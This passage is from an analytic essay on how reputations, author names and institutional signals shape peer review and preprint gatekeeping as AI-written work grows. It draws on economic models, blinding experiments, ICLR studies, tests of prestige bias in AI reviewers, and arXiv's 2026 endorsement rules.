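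The loss also shrinks when people have to use a name whether or not it is reliable. Lovén cites the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated. Their ratings of corporate debt stayed informative for three decades because the agencies had reputations to lose. Their ratings of complex financial products then failed badly, because issuers could shop around for a favourable rating, the fees outweighed caution, and regulations required investors to use ratings regardless of their accuracy. Lovén notes that some scientific journals also charge the authors they publish, but nobody is yet required to use their certification. That could change if funders required certified papers without auditing the certifiers.

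A label can outlast the check behind it in a much smaller setting too. *Verified, not generated* (2026) examined a university course in which experts had verified AI-written study materials. Students trusted the "verified" label largely because they knew the verifier from tutorials. The study warns that students could go on trusting it after the checking had become cursory, for instance because there was too much material for the verifier to check carefully. It recommends recording who checked what, and when.

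### Why an institution's name is harder to protect

A freelance programmer who skips a check bears the whole loss when someone finds the error, while an employee who skips one shares the damage to the company's reputation with everyone else there. Suppose the company would lose 50 and the employee responsible would bear a tenth of that, in lost bonuses or prospects. With a 0.3 chance of an error, the employee's expected loss would be 0.3 × 5, or 1.5, even if customers caught every error. That is less than the 2 it costs to check. In this example, an employee who bears less than about 13% of the company's loss has no selfish reason to check.

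*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict. In its illustrative example, a worker gets a task right 75% of the time and AI gets it right 65% of the time. The institution gains 14 from a success and loses 12 from a failure, while the worker gains 8 or loses 6. The worker's effort lowers the institution's payoff by only 30% as much as it lowers the worker's. If the effort of doing the task by hand lowers the worker's payoff by 3, the worker gets 1.5 on average from doing it by hand and 3.1 from handing it to AI without checking. The institution gets 6.6 from work done by hand and 4.9 from unchecked AI work. A worker who is poor at spotting AI's errors will therefore hand over the task and skip the check, without being irrational or overestimating the AI.

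Huang and colleagues also find that behaviour can change abruptly with a small difference in the ability to spot errors. Of two employees with almost the same ability, one may check AI output while the other forwards it unread, and both work under the same employer's name.

The economist Jean Tirole explained how such a name can survive. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) treats a group's reputation as the sum of its members' imperfectly observed records, and the working paper that preceded it (Tirole, 1993) works through the case of a firm. Outsiders would ignore the group's record if they could see every member's perfectly, and members would have no selfish reason to protect the group's name if nobody could see their individual records. A car buyer does not know who assembled the car and cannot punish a careless worker, so the buyer responds to the manufacturer's record.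 The manufacturer then has to respond to its workers' records, and it can fire a careless worker.

In Tirole's model of the firm, some workers always do good work, some never do, and the rest, whom Tirole calls opportunists, do good work only when they benefit from it. Customers pay according to the firm's average quality, and the workers share the revenue. Opportunists at a firm with a good reputation earn enough to want to keep their jobs, so they work carefully to avoid being fired. The same people would be careless at a firm with a bad reputation, because the job pays too little to be worth protecting. Two firms can therefore hire from the same pool of workers and end up with very different reputations, each an accurate reflection of the firm's work.

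The good outcome depends on how much effort a worker saves by cutting corners and how likely the firm is to find out. Language models, which appeared long after Tirole wrote, affect both. Someone who forwards AI output unread saves nearly all the effort of the task, and a manager may find the polished result hard to tell from careful work. A firm that relied on dismissal to protect its name may therefore need to inspect its staff's work more often, while AI increases the amount of work to inspect. Law firms and universities face this problem.

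Other economists have found advantages in a shared name. *Collective Brand Reputation* (Nocke and Strausz, 2023) studies brands whose quality depends on both a central owner and local businesses, as in a franchise. Pooling evidence from many markets gives customers a better measure of the owner's conduct, which gives the owner more reason to maintain quality, but the local businesses can free-ride on one another. A university is in a similar position if its leadership sets the rules and its departments do the work. *The benefit of collective reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2019) studies two firms that share a brand and that customers cannot tell apart. In the long run each firm can free-ride on the other's investment, but in the short run sharing the brand makes them less tempted to exploit its good name.

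Sharing a reputation can also cost a lot of money. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) reports that after Volkswagen's emissions scandal in 2015, annual US sales of the other German carmakers' vehicles fell by 34.6%, and buyers valued those vehicles at $2,057 less on average. An institution with a famous name therefore has good reason to police its members. But the other carmakers lost sales because of decisions made at Volkswagen, so even a large collective loss may not fall on the people who could have prevented it.

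### Why prestige lags behind quality

Reputations summarise past work, so they can take a long time to reflect a change in behaviour. Suppose the programmer with thirty sound fixes starts forwarding AI output unread, and three of the next ten fixes are bad. The programmer's overall record is still 37 out of 40, or about 93%, although only 70% of the recent fixes are sound. If nobody notices some of the bad fixes, the record will look even better. Recipients can reduce the delay by giving more weight to recent work, as Yao's finding about old Kaggle medals suggests they should, but then they have less evidence.

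An institution's record changes even more slowly, because it covers many people and often many decades. It can also be slow to recover. In Tirole's theory, a firm that goes through a period of lax management may never regain its reputation if it fires workers only when it has evidence against them. Opportunistic workers who began cutting corners keep doing so, and newcomers are distrusted because of what earlier workers did. Since the firm's poor reputation makes their jobs less valuable, the newcomers have less reason to be careful. Tirole also derives conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation.

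You and colleagues apply a similar idea to journals and conferences, calling high prestige a "deceptive lagging indicator". In their model, reviewers verify a share *q* of submissions and judge the rest by surface signals. The correlation between reviewers' scores and the true quality of the work is

$$\rho=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(1-q)^2 r}}$$

where *r* compares how much the errors in judging by surface signals vary with how much true quality varies. Suppose reviewers verify only a quarter of submissions and *r* is 0.2. The correlation is still 0.95, so the venue appears to be choosing well.

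Authors may already have changed their behaviour. In the model, they divide their effort between making the work sound and making it look good. Appearance helps only when reviewers don't verify the work, so its average return is (1−*q*)*γ*, where *q* is the share of submissions verified and *γ* is the return on appearance in an unverified review. If this exceeds the return on the first bit of effort put into soundness, authors do best to put all their effort into appearance. With *γ* at 1 and a return on soundness of 0.7, authors stop working on soundness once reviewers verify less than 30% of submissions. The venue with a correlation of 0.95 already verifies less than that.

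The correlation measures only how well reviewers rank the papers they receive. It can stay high while all the papers get worse, so it is a poor guide to what the venue's name is worth. You et al. call the collapse mathematically inevitable if verification capacity stays fixed while AI output grows. This assumes that authors care only about their scores, but many scientists want to be right, and others expect later readers to find their mistakes. The model gives a good reason to distrust old prestige after a sudden fall in the share of work that reviewers verify. It cannot show how far any particular journal has declined, because You et al. did not measure any real venue's prestige against its current quality.

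### What happens to the papers nobody reads

An author's name can matter even if a journal hides it from reviewers, because readers still see it. Fourie (2026), in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, asks how the reward for a good reputation depends on what the journal does with papers its reviewers have no time to read.

In Fourie's main example, experts review a random quarter of submissions and judge them without error. The journal can reject the remaining papers unread or have a machine screen them. The screen passes 75% of good papers and 20% of bad ones. Papers that pass get the same public approval as those approved by experts, so readers cannot tell them apart. Readers value each paper at the probability that it is good, given what they can see.

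Rejecting unread papers keeps every bad paper from getting the stamp, but it also leaves many good papers without one, so a missing stamp is only mild evidence against a paper. The stamp is worth the difference between the average stamped paper and the average unstamped one, and that difference can be smaller under the stricter policy. If 20% of submissions are good, the stamp is worth 0.842 when the journal rejects unread papers and 0.523 when it screens them. If 60% are good, it is worth 0.471 with rejection and 0.642 with screening. The stamp is worth the same under both policies when 41% are good.

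Fourie then divides authors into groups that readers can recognise, for example by university, and that produce different shares of good work. The table shows how readers value an unstamped paper from two groups that mostly produce weak papers and two that mostly produce good ones. The individual values are calculated from Fourie's formula.

| Share of the group's papers that are good | Value if the journal rejects unread papers | Value if a machine screens them |
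|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.158 | 0.052 |
| 30% | 0.243 | 0.086 |
| *Gap between these groups* | *0.085* | *0.034* |
| 80% | 0.750 | 0.469 |
| 90% | 0.871 | 0.665 |
| *Gap between these groups* | *0.121* | *0.196* |

Under screening, an unstamped paper has failed either an expert's review or the machine's, so a missing stamp counts more against every author. For the weak groups, it pushes both values close to zero, so they can differ only slightly. For the strong groups, it lowers the 80% group's value much more than the 90% group's, so the gap widens. A journal that rejects papers unread therefore increases the reward for pedigree among weaker groups, even if its reviewers never see a name. In Fourie's model, this always happens when the two groups' shares of good work add up to less than 100%.

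A university's name is equally informative under both policies. Before review, the odds that a paper is good are about 1.7 times as high in the 30% group as in the 20% group, and the ratio is the same among unstamped papers, whether the journal rejects or screens. The gap in value changes because readers reward the probability that a paper is good, and the same ratio of odds can mean a large or small difference in probability. A widening gap between famous and obscure universities therefore doesn't prove that readers have become more biased or that the universities' names have become more informative.

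If the journal rejects everything its experts do not read, every stamped paper is good, so the name of the author's group makes no difference. If a machine lets some bad papers through, readers have reason to look at the name even when a paper has the stamp.

Screening of this kind may soon be common. In August 2026, Refine, an AI tool that runs technical checks on economics papers, announced partnerships with two leading publishers. Authors can use such tools too. In Fourie's model, they can run the journal's screen before submitting and pay to repair whatever it would flag. The repairs help a paper pass without improving its contribution. An author with a bad paper gains as much from them as one with a good paper, so paying for them doesn't indicate quality.

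When some authors repair flagged papers and others do not, the stamp's value must equal the cost of repair divided by the share of papers that go to the screen, plus any fee for displaying the stamp. If the stamp were worth more, every author would repair their flagged papers, and if it were worth less, nobody would. For example, if there is no fee, a repair costs 0.3 and three-quarters of papers go to the screen, the stamp is worth 0.4, regardless of how accurate the screen was in trials.

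If papers are easy enough to repair, every screened paper passes. When 20% of submissions are good, this cuts the stamp's value from 0.523 to 0.250. When 60% are good, the value rises slightly, from 0.642 to 0.667, because the screen no longer turns away good papers. Readers then rely on the author's name again to distinguish among stamped papers. By Fourie's formulas, a stamped paper from a group where 20% of submissions are good is worth 0.25, and one from a group where 30% are good is worth 0.36, a slightly larger difference than before any review.

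Fourie chose the numbers to illustrate the model, and several of its assumptions are unrealistic. Reviewers make mistakes and do not pick papers at random. Submitting takes time, which could discourage weaker authors from trying a strict journal. A good paper that one journal rejects unread can appear in another, so it does not have to stay in the unstamped pool. The main results would also no longer hold if the journal revealed which papers an expert had read, because readers would then value the two kinds of approval separately.

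The model also leaves out the reputation that authors could lose. In the model, authors finish their papers before the journal chooses a policy, so the prospect of an expert reading their work cannot make them more careful. It also assumes that readers know exactly how often each group produces good work, while real readers have to guess from old reputations. Fourie proposes measuring this by giving the same manuscripts to both a machine screen and independent experts, with separate results for each group of authors.

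## How far an author's name moves peer review

Researchers have tested how much names matter in peer review by showing authors' names to some reviewers and hiding them from others. In single-blind review, reviewers see the authors' names and affiliations, but authors do not learn who reviewed them. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is. Reviewers show prestige bias if they judge the same paper differently when they see a famous name, even if famous authors usually do write better papers. Most experiments have found some prestige bias, though its size varies widely. Nobody has shown that it has grown since AI-written papers became common.

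### Experiments from before the AI flood

In 1982, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci reported that they had resubmitted twelve published papers to the same journals under false author names and invented institutions, such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". The journals recognised three. Reviewers rejected eight of the other nine, often because of serious flaws in the methods. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, note that the result also raised doubts about whether journals would make the same decision twice even if the names stayed the same. When a machine-learning conference sent some of its papers through two parallel committees, the results implied that only 38–64% of accepted papers would be accepted again.

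*Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining that accepted 15.6% of its submissions in 2017. The organisers randomly split the reviewers into two groups and showed the authors' names and affiliations to only one. They assigned two reviewers from each group to every paper, and 500 papers remained at the end. The researchers then estimated how likely a reviewer who saw the names was to favour a paper, given how highly the blind reviewers had rated it.

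Among papers that blind reviewers rated equally, the odds of a favourable review were 1.63 times as high for those with a famous author, 1.58 times as high for those with an author from one of the top 50 universities for computer science, and 2.10 times as high for those with an author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook. A 20% chance of a favourable review would rise to about 29%, 28% and 34% respectively.

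Some of this may not be bias. The blind ratings measure quality only roughly, since the two blind reviewers' scores correlated at 0.38. If the big companies' papers were better than those ratings indicated, the multipliers partly reflect that difference in quality. Reviewers could also request papers to review. Those who saw names requested about a fifth fewer and favoured top universities and companies, so some papers may have gone to reviewers who already liked their authors' work. Tomkins and colleagues did not randomise these requests, and they warn readers to allow for this.

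In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) avoided both problems by using a single manuscript. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, wrote it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. The editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some neither. The table covers the 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, so the name could not affect who agreed to review.

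| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Both authors worked at the same institute, so this is an effect of personal reputation. It fits what the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect in 1968. He argued that eminent scientists get too much credit for their work, while unknown ones get too little for comparable work. Huber and colleagues found both, with Smith's name cutting rejections by about 26 percentage points compared with the anonymous version and Inoua's raising them by about 17.

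Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave the paper higher marks on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. All reviewers saw the same data and figures. The name seems to have affected what reviewers thought they had found by checking, whereas in the maintainer's case a prior helps decide whether to check at all.

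Smith's name also made it easier to find reviewers. Of the people who replied to an invitation showing it, 38.5% agreed to review, compared with 30.7% when the invitation named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. When reviewers are scarce, a famous name can therefore help a paper get checked as well as approved. People who knew the paper was by Inoua when they agreed to review it were more lenient than those who learned this afterwards. When the analysis included these more lenient reviewers, Inoua's name was no longer a statistically significant disadvantage compared with anonymity, but Smith's name was still an advantage.

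That experiment compared a Nobel laureate with a near-unknown, which is an extreme contrast, and it used only one paper. Other studies have found weaker or less consistent effects. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports a survey in which 899 professors at American schools of public health each rated four abstracts. Changing the authors' affiliation from a poor country to a rich one made the professors more likely to recommend one of the abstracts to a colleague, but the results for the other three were inconclusive. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, reviewers who saw names favoured papers with more senior coauthors, but their ratings predicted eventual publication about as well as blind reviewers' ratings did.

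Seeing authors' names may make reviewers agree more often without making them more accurate. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports that reviewers disagreed more once a conference hid the authors' identities, and that prestige bias fell less than the researchers had hoped. When two reviewers recognise the same famous author, their opinions are not fully independent.

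All these experiments measure how names affect people who have examined at least an abstract, and usually a whole paper. By the rule in the previous section, names should matter most for work that nobody has time to examine. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about editors who reject papers unread, who could rely on names much more heavily.

### When a preprint reveals the authors

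ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes all its reviews, is officially double-blind, but it lets authors post their papers on arXiv before review, where anyone who searches for the title can see who wrote them. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this to study more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026 in *Who Pays for Open Review?* They counted a paper as open if it appeared on arXiv before reviewing began in October 2025, and as blind if it was still not there when the conference announced its decisions in January 2026. They left out papers posted in between.

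Comparing the ratings of famous and obscure authors is not enough, because famous authors may write better papers. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared how steeply ratings rise with reputation in the two groups. Let *π* be an author's reputation, *q*(*π*) the average quality of papers by authors with that reputation, and *γ* the weight that reviewers give to reputation itself. A reviewer who cannot see the author has to assume the average reputation, written as *π* with a bar. The expected ratings are then

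$$\text{blind: } q(\pi)+\gamma\bar{\pi}\qquad\qquad \text{open: } q(\pi)+\gamma\pi$$

The quality term is the same in both, so any difference between the two slopes is *γ*. In this model, revealing names helps authors with above-average reputations and hurts those with below-average reputations.

The researchers sorted institutions into ten tiers, using a world ranking for universities and an AI model's judgment for companies. When they averaged the tiers of a paper's authors, the rating rose by 0.071 points per tier for open papers and 0.050 for blind ones. The difference of 0.021 points per tier was statistically significant (p = 0.008) and adds up to 0.19 points between the bottom tier and the top, on a scale from 0 to 10. When they used only the most prestigious author, the difference was smaller but still significant. When they used only the first author, it was 0.06 points and not significant.

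Prestigious authors keep most of their advantage when no preprint identifies them. The slope for blind papers was 70% to 86% of the slope for open ones, depending on how the researchers scored a paper's authors. This could be because prestigious authors write better papers, or because reviewers guess who wrote a paper from its topic and references.

An extra 0.19 points can matter to a paper near the acceptance threshold, but it will not get a bad paper accepted. Among open papers, having a top author one tier higher was associated with a 2.5-percentage-point higher chance of reaching an average rating of 4.5, which is near that threshold. The increase was only 0.2 percentage points for reaching a rating of 2 and 0.3 for reaching a rating of 7. Because so many papers have ratings near the middle, a small, equal boost to every paper would produce much the same pattern. The pattern is therefore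 not evidence that reviewers show favouritism only in close calls.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. Authors chose whether to post a preprint, and those who did came from more highly ranked institutions. If prestigious groups are especially likely to post their strongest papers early, the slopes would differ even if reviewers ignored names. The researchers therefore treat their figure as an upper bound on the effect. But many reviewers probably never saw the preprints, so the effect on those who did could be larger.

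ICLR 2026 also had a breach of anonymity in November 2025, when someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that hosts the conference's reviews, and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (the senior reviewers who recommend which papers to accept) for many submissions. ICLR then received reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment that pressured reviewers to change their scores. It restored every score to what it had been before authors replied to their reviews, which was also before the flaw existed. According to its timeline, it reassigned the area chairs on November 28. *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) describes the effect on ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for language-technology conferences, as very minor.

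Restoring the scores should have kept the leak from affecting the ratings that Zhao and colleagues studied. The new area chairs may still have seen the leaked names, which matters for research on the final decisions.

### Why a lower acceptance rate need not mean a higher bar

Reviewers' scores determine whether most ICLR papers are accepted, but area chairs must use their own judgment on the rest. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examines those decisions for 10,416 papers from the 2019 to 2025 conferences, all with scores close to the level at which half of papers are accepted. The researchers could identify authors' institutions from 2021 onward.

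Area chairs were less likely to accept papers with no author from a top-25 computer-science institution than other papers with the same reviewer scores. The gap was 0.5 percentage points in one half of the data and 1.6 in the other. It was 3.4 points among papers that a preprint had made identifiable before the decision, and 0.2 among the rest.

The gap is small, and the evidence for it is uneven. When Ibrahim and colleagues randomly shuffled the prestige labels within each year, they often got a gap as large in both halves of the data. Their strongest evidence is from ICLR 2026, which they had planned in advance to use as a fresh test. The gap there was larger, at 2.8 points, and passed the shuffling test, but the data come from the year of the leak. The advantage also did not rise steadily with prestige. Compared with authors outside the top 25 institutions, those at institutions ranked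 11th to 25th had an advantage of 1.7 points, and those in the top ten had one of only 0.5.

Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues found no reliable prestige gap in the reviewers' scores. The two results are compatible because Ibrahim and colleagues selected papers with nearly equal scores, which left little room for a gap, while Zhao and colleagues looked at the whole range.

Even a real gap in decisions does not prove that area chairs are unfair. They read the paper, the reviews and the authors' replies, and may notice merits not reflected in the scores. Researchers who study discrimination use an outcome test to check for unfairness. If police search one group of drivers on weaker suspicion than others, their searches of that group should find contraband less often. Similarly, suppose area chairs accept a paper from a top institution if it has at least a 50% chance of being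 good, but require 60% from everyone else. Barely accepted papers from lesser-known institutions should then do better in later years than barely accepted papers from top ones. The rejected papers from lesser-known institutions should also include good ones that a fair area chair would have accepted.

Averages can mislead here because one group may have more outstanding papers that would clear any bar. Comparing only borderline papers reduces this problem. Ibrahim and colleagues also required two findings before concluding that a group faced a higher bar: a lower acceptance rate at equal scores and better outcomes afterwards. ICLR publishes its rejected papers, so the researchers could trace what happened to most of them, whereas police records don't include what was in the cars that officers did not search.

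They measured citations, two kinds of novelty, how often later research cited a paper instead of the work it built on, and where rejected papers eventually appeared. They made the same comparisons by country and by gender, for 27 tests in all, and found no evidence that any group with a lower acceptance rate faced a higher bar. Papers without an author from a top-25 institution later received somewhat fewer citations than papers with such an author and the same scores, whether ICLR had accepted or rejected them.

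This result is consistent with area chairs using prestige as an accurate prior. Suppose two papers have the same scores, and 55% of such papers from top institutions are good, compared with 45% of those from elsewhere. An area chair who accepts any paper with at least a 50% chance of being good would accept the paper from the top institution and reject the other, if nothing else distinguished them. To reach 50%, the other paper would need extra evidence, such as a convincing reply to the reviewers, that is about 1.2 times as likely to come with a good paper as with a bad one.

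If the area chair judges institutions accurately, the papers that barely get in have the same chance of being good wherever they come from, so they do equally well later and the outcome test detects no difference. But the author from the lesser-known institution still had to provide stronger evidence, which economists call statistical discrimination. If the area chair overrated top institutions, some papers from those institutions would get in with less than a 50% chance of being good, and the outcome test might detect this.

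The preprint pattern also suggests that names influence area chairs, since an area chair who saw hidden merit in the manuscript itself would see it whether or not the paper was on arXiv. But authors choose which papers to post, and Ibrahim and colleagues cannot show that any area chair looked up an author or saw a preprint.

Reviewers could also hold papers from less famous institutions to a higher bar without it showing up in these outcomes. Papers from famous institutions may attract more citations than equally good papers from elsewhere (the Matthew effect), which would hide the difference in quality. The researchers adjusted for authors' earlier citations, but this may not remove the whole advantage. They could trace only about 70% of rejected papers, and under extreme assumptions about the rest, the citation results could go in either direction. Even if an author's reputation accurately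 predicted a paper's quality, relying on it would still defeat the purpose of double-blind review, which is to have each paper judged without regard to its author.

### How to tell whether AI has made names matter more

Neither ICLR study shows that reliance on names is growing because of AI. Zhao and colleagues looked at a single year, and Ibrahim and colleagues combined several years to estimate the gap at equal scores. The studies therefore don't test the prediction by Kusumegi and colleagues that reviewers will turn to pedigree as polished prose loses its value.

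Ibrahim and colleagues report raw acceptance rates for borderline papers in three of the years, which is the closest thing to a comparison over time.

| ICLR year | With a top-25 author | Without one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 55.7% | 45.2% | 10.5 points |
| 2024 | 49.5% | 40.2% | 9.3 points |
| 2025 | 48.3% | 44.9% | 3.4 points |

These differences shrink as AI use spreads, contrary to the prediction. But they are not between papers with equal scores, so they could also reflect changes in which papers were borderline. Among papers with equal scores, the gap was 2.8 points in 2026, compared with 0.9 points for earlier years combined. That increase might support the prediction, but it rests on a single year, and the leak had disrupted that year's reviewing.

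A better comparison would estimate the gap at equal scores for each year separately, using the same definitions of a borderline paper and a top institution. ICLR's 2021 and 2022 rounds ended before ChatGPT's release and could serve as the baseline. If area chairs have come to rely more on names, the gap should have grown among papers whose preprints revealed who wrote them and stayed about the same among the rest. Researchers would also need the papers' later outcomes, because the gap could also grow if papers from the two groups of institutions had become less alike in quality.

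Even then, something other than AI could be responsible. Ibrahim and colleagues counted 395 borderline papers in 2019 and 3,613 in 2025, but a conference can grow that fast because its field is popular. It would help to compare research areas where reviewers' workloads grew at similar rates but the amount of AI-written work differed greatly. Repeating an experiment like that of Huber and colleagues every few years, with new manuscripts and the same choice of names, would provide the most convincing evidence. Journals could extend the experiment to editors' initial screening, when an author's name is most likely to replace a check of the work.

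### Why AI reviewers can share the bias

Reviewers increasingly use AI too. The makers of Pangram, the detection program that *Organization Science* used, estimate that AI wrote the full text of about a fifth of the reviews at ICLR 2026. Experiments show that authors' names often influence AI reviewers, even though these reviewers have no careers to advance or famous colleagues to please.

Zhao and colleagues gave 600 ICLR submissions to five recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model rated every paper without author information, and again with a line describing the author as little-known, mid-career or eminent (a senior researcher with over 100,000 citations). Four of the five models rated the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher with the eminent author than with the little-known one. The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol.

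Giving the models more of the paper did not remove the effect. The gap averaged 0.39 points across the five models when they were given only the abstract and 0.32 when they were given the whole main text. The exact size is uncertain because Zhao and colleagues report an average of 0.32 points for their standard setup in one comparison and 0.18 in another. These gaps are not comparable to the 0.06 to 0.19 points in the human ratings, because the models were given a blunt description of the author beside the paper, while a human reviewer might never have come across the preprint.

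Institutions' names have a similar effect. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine older models on 252 papers from ICLR 2025, changing only details about the author. All nine favoured highly ranked universities. When Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated accepted papers, it rated the version from the stronger university higher in 25.2% of comparisons and lower in 7.4%, and the rest were ties. A long list of publications also raised ratings. Some reviews cited the university openly. One took Carnegie Mellon University as "a good sign", and another noted that an author at the University of Lagos might lack resources.

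A model can have a preference that its printed ratings hide. Before it prints a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible one. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used these to calculate an average, which they call a soft rating:

$$\text{soft rating}=\sum_i r_i\,P(r_i)$$

Here *P*(*r*) is the probability of rating *r*. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to a 6 and 30% to an 8 when the author is from an obscure university, and 60% and 40% when the author is from a famous one. It prints a 6 both times, but the soft rating rises from 6.6 to 6.8. Ministral 8B, a small model, printed the same rating for both universities in 94.2% of comparisons between accepted papers. Its soft ratings favoured the stronger university in 68.6% of comparisons and the weaker one in 26.6%. These percentages don't measure the size of the differences, many of which may be tiny. The differences would matter to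 a conference that ranked papers by soft ratings, but much less to one that used only the printed scores.

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, tested one older model, GPT-4o mini, on ten papers published in a leading science journal. They attached 40 invented names to each paper and varied the affiliation among Harvard, Stanford and two less prestigious public universities nearby. Papers attributed to the public universities scored about 1% lower on quality when the model acted as editor and 0.6% lower when it acted as reviewer. The model also recommended rejecting them half a percentage point more often, but that result did not hold up well under stricter statistical tests. All ten papers had already passed peer review, so few were close to rejection, and prestige might matter more for weaker submissions.

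Naming any author lowered the share of rejection recommendations by 1.7 percentage points, from an average of 6.7%. Since this is more than the penalty for a less prestigious university, part of the effect probably has little to do with prestige. The model may treat a paper with a named author as more credible than an anonymous one.

AI reviewers can pick up such habits from their training text, in which praise, prizes and citations cluster around famous institutions. Howell and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to reduce bias by gender and race but not by institutional status. To probe for assumptions about academic careers, they had a related model, GPT-4.1 nano, generate CVs for the same names and universities. It gave tenure far more often to people at Harvard and Stanford, although tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. Unlike an area chair's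 prior, which may be accurate, a model's can be a stereotype. Human reviewers differ in whom they admire, but a journal that used one model for every submission would apply the same stereotype to all of them.

The obvious remedy is to hide the author's identity from the model. Howell and colleagues recommend this over instructing the model to be fair, which earlier research found unreliable. It should also be easier to hide a name from a model than from a person, because the journal controls the text the model receives and can check it for names. The journal would lose any real information the name carried, but a reviewer who is meant to examine the paper should need it least. Hiding the name doesn't settle whether the model can tell if the paper is correct.

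Removing the name may not be enough. Without internet access, GPT-4o mini correctly named who wrote six of the ten papers, because preprints or news coverage had put them in its training data. Howell and colleagues had to alter titles and abstracts before it stopped recognising the papers. A model that can search the web might find a preprint in seconds. The references are another clue. Tomkins and colleagues cite automated methods from long before today's models that identified an anonymous paper's authors 40–50% of the time, and 80% of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. The most famous authors are therefore the hardest to hide. A journal could cut off web access and remove citations that give the authors away, but the reviewer may need some of those earlier papers to check the new one.

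## How arXiv stopped relying on institutional email addresses

The preprint server arXiv uses facts about authors to decide who may submit, whereas a journal can hide an author's name from its reviewers. Until January 2026, a newcomer with a university email address could usually submit without anyone vouching for them. arXiv then stopped treating the address as sufficient, which is the clearest case so far of a recipient deciding that an institutional signal was no longer reliable.

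### What a university address was worth

arXiv grew out of a system that depended even more on institutions. In the 1980s, physics institutes posted paper copies of new preprints to their friends. Harvard would send a single copy to Princeton or Berkeley but not to every university, as arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, recalls in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026). The physicist Paul Ginsparg automated the exchange in 1991. The early authors were professional researchers, so arXiv relied on what Sigurðsson calls reputational risk. Anyone who posted bad papers would soon be known for it.

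arXiv's volunteer moderators still rely heavily on authors' records. If an author's earlier papers caused no problems, the next one usually passes unless something raises a concern, while new authors get a closer look. In most cases a moderator glances at the title and abstract, and often knows the people involved. This can catch nonsense and papers in the wrong category, but it does not verify results.

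A submitter needs an endorsement for the paper's subject area before arXiv will consider the paper. Under the old rule, arXiv generally gave one automatically to people from known academic institutions, who could show their affiliation with an email address. Other newcomers usually had to get one from an author with enough recent papers in the area. arXiv sets that number low enough that most scientists who have been active for a few years can endorse. Moderators could still reject papers from people who had been endorsed automatically.

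### Why the address stopped being enough

On 21 January 2026, after a trial in mathematics, arXiv stopped automatically endorsing people who had only an institutional email address. Its page *Math Endorsement* describes the current ways to get endorsed in mathematics.

| First-time submitter | Usual route before | Route now |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional address, no earlier arXiv paper | Automatic | An established author must endorse |
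| Institutional address and a claimed paper that a co-author submitted | Automatic | Automatic |
| No institutional address | An established author must endorse | An established author must endorse |

The institution still matters under this rule, because a mathematician who has co-authored an arXiv paper but has no institutional address does not qualify automatically. The address is now one of two requirements, and the other is a previous arXiv paper. Co-authoring that paper also involves some vouching, since an earlier author was willing to share a paper with the newcomer.

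Ralph Wijers, then chair of arXiv's editorial council, said the change was meant to reduce a rising number of fraudulent submissions, a large fraction of them AI-generated. According to Library Learning Space (2026), Wijers mainly wanted to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. A university address does little to exclude them, since universities give addresses to first-year students as well as professors. This probably mattered less before AI, when few first-year students could produce a passable paper.

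An endorser may know more about a newcomer than an email address shows. arXiv asks endorsers either to know the applicant or to see the paper, and to turn away anyone unfamiliar with the basic facts of the field. It does not expect them to read the paper in detail or check that it is correct. It also keeps endorsements private, so a careless endorser may lose the right to endorse but not the respect of colleagues, and risks less than someone who signs a letter of recommendation.

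### Passing the check to others and punishing carelessness

In October 2025, three months before the endorsement change, arXiv's computer-science section began requiring survey articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, to be peer-reviewed and accepted by a journal or conference before it considers them. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv blamed low-effort articles written with language models. Neither kind of article needs new experiments or proofs, so both are especially easy to generate. The rule saves moderators work, but readers no longer get these papers before peer review, and such early access is the usual reason for having a preprint server.

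In May 2026, arXiv began to consider the author's own record. Thomas Dietterich, chair of its computer-science section, announced a one-year ban for submissions with incontrovertible evidence that the authors had not checked a language model's output. The code of conduct he cited, as quoted by FlowingData (2026), makes each author fully responsible for a paper's contents, however they were generated. His examples of evidence, listed by 404 Media, include invented references and comments left by the model, such as a note to replace a table's illustrative data with real numbers.

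Dietterich argues that nothing in a paper with such evidence can be trusted. The argument is convincing for the table, because an author who missed that note can hardly have checked the results. One invented reference among fifty is weaker evidence, since an author might check an experiment carefully but barely look at the bibliography.

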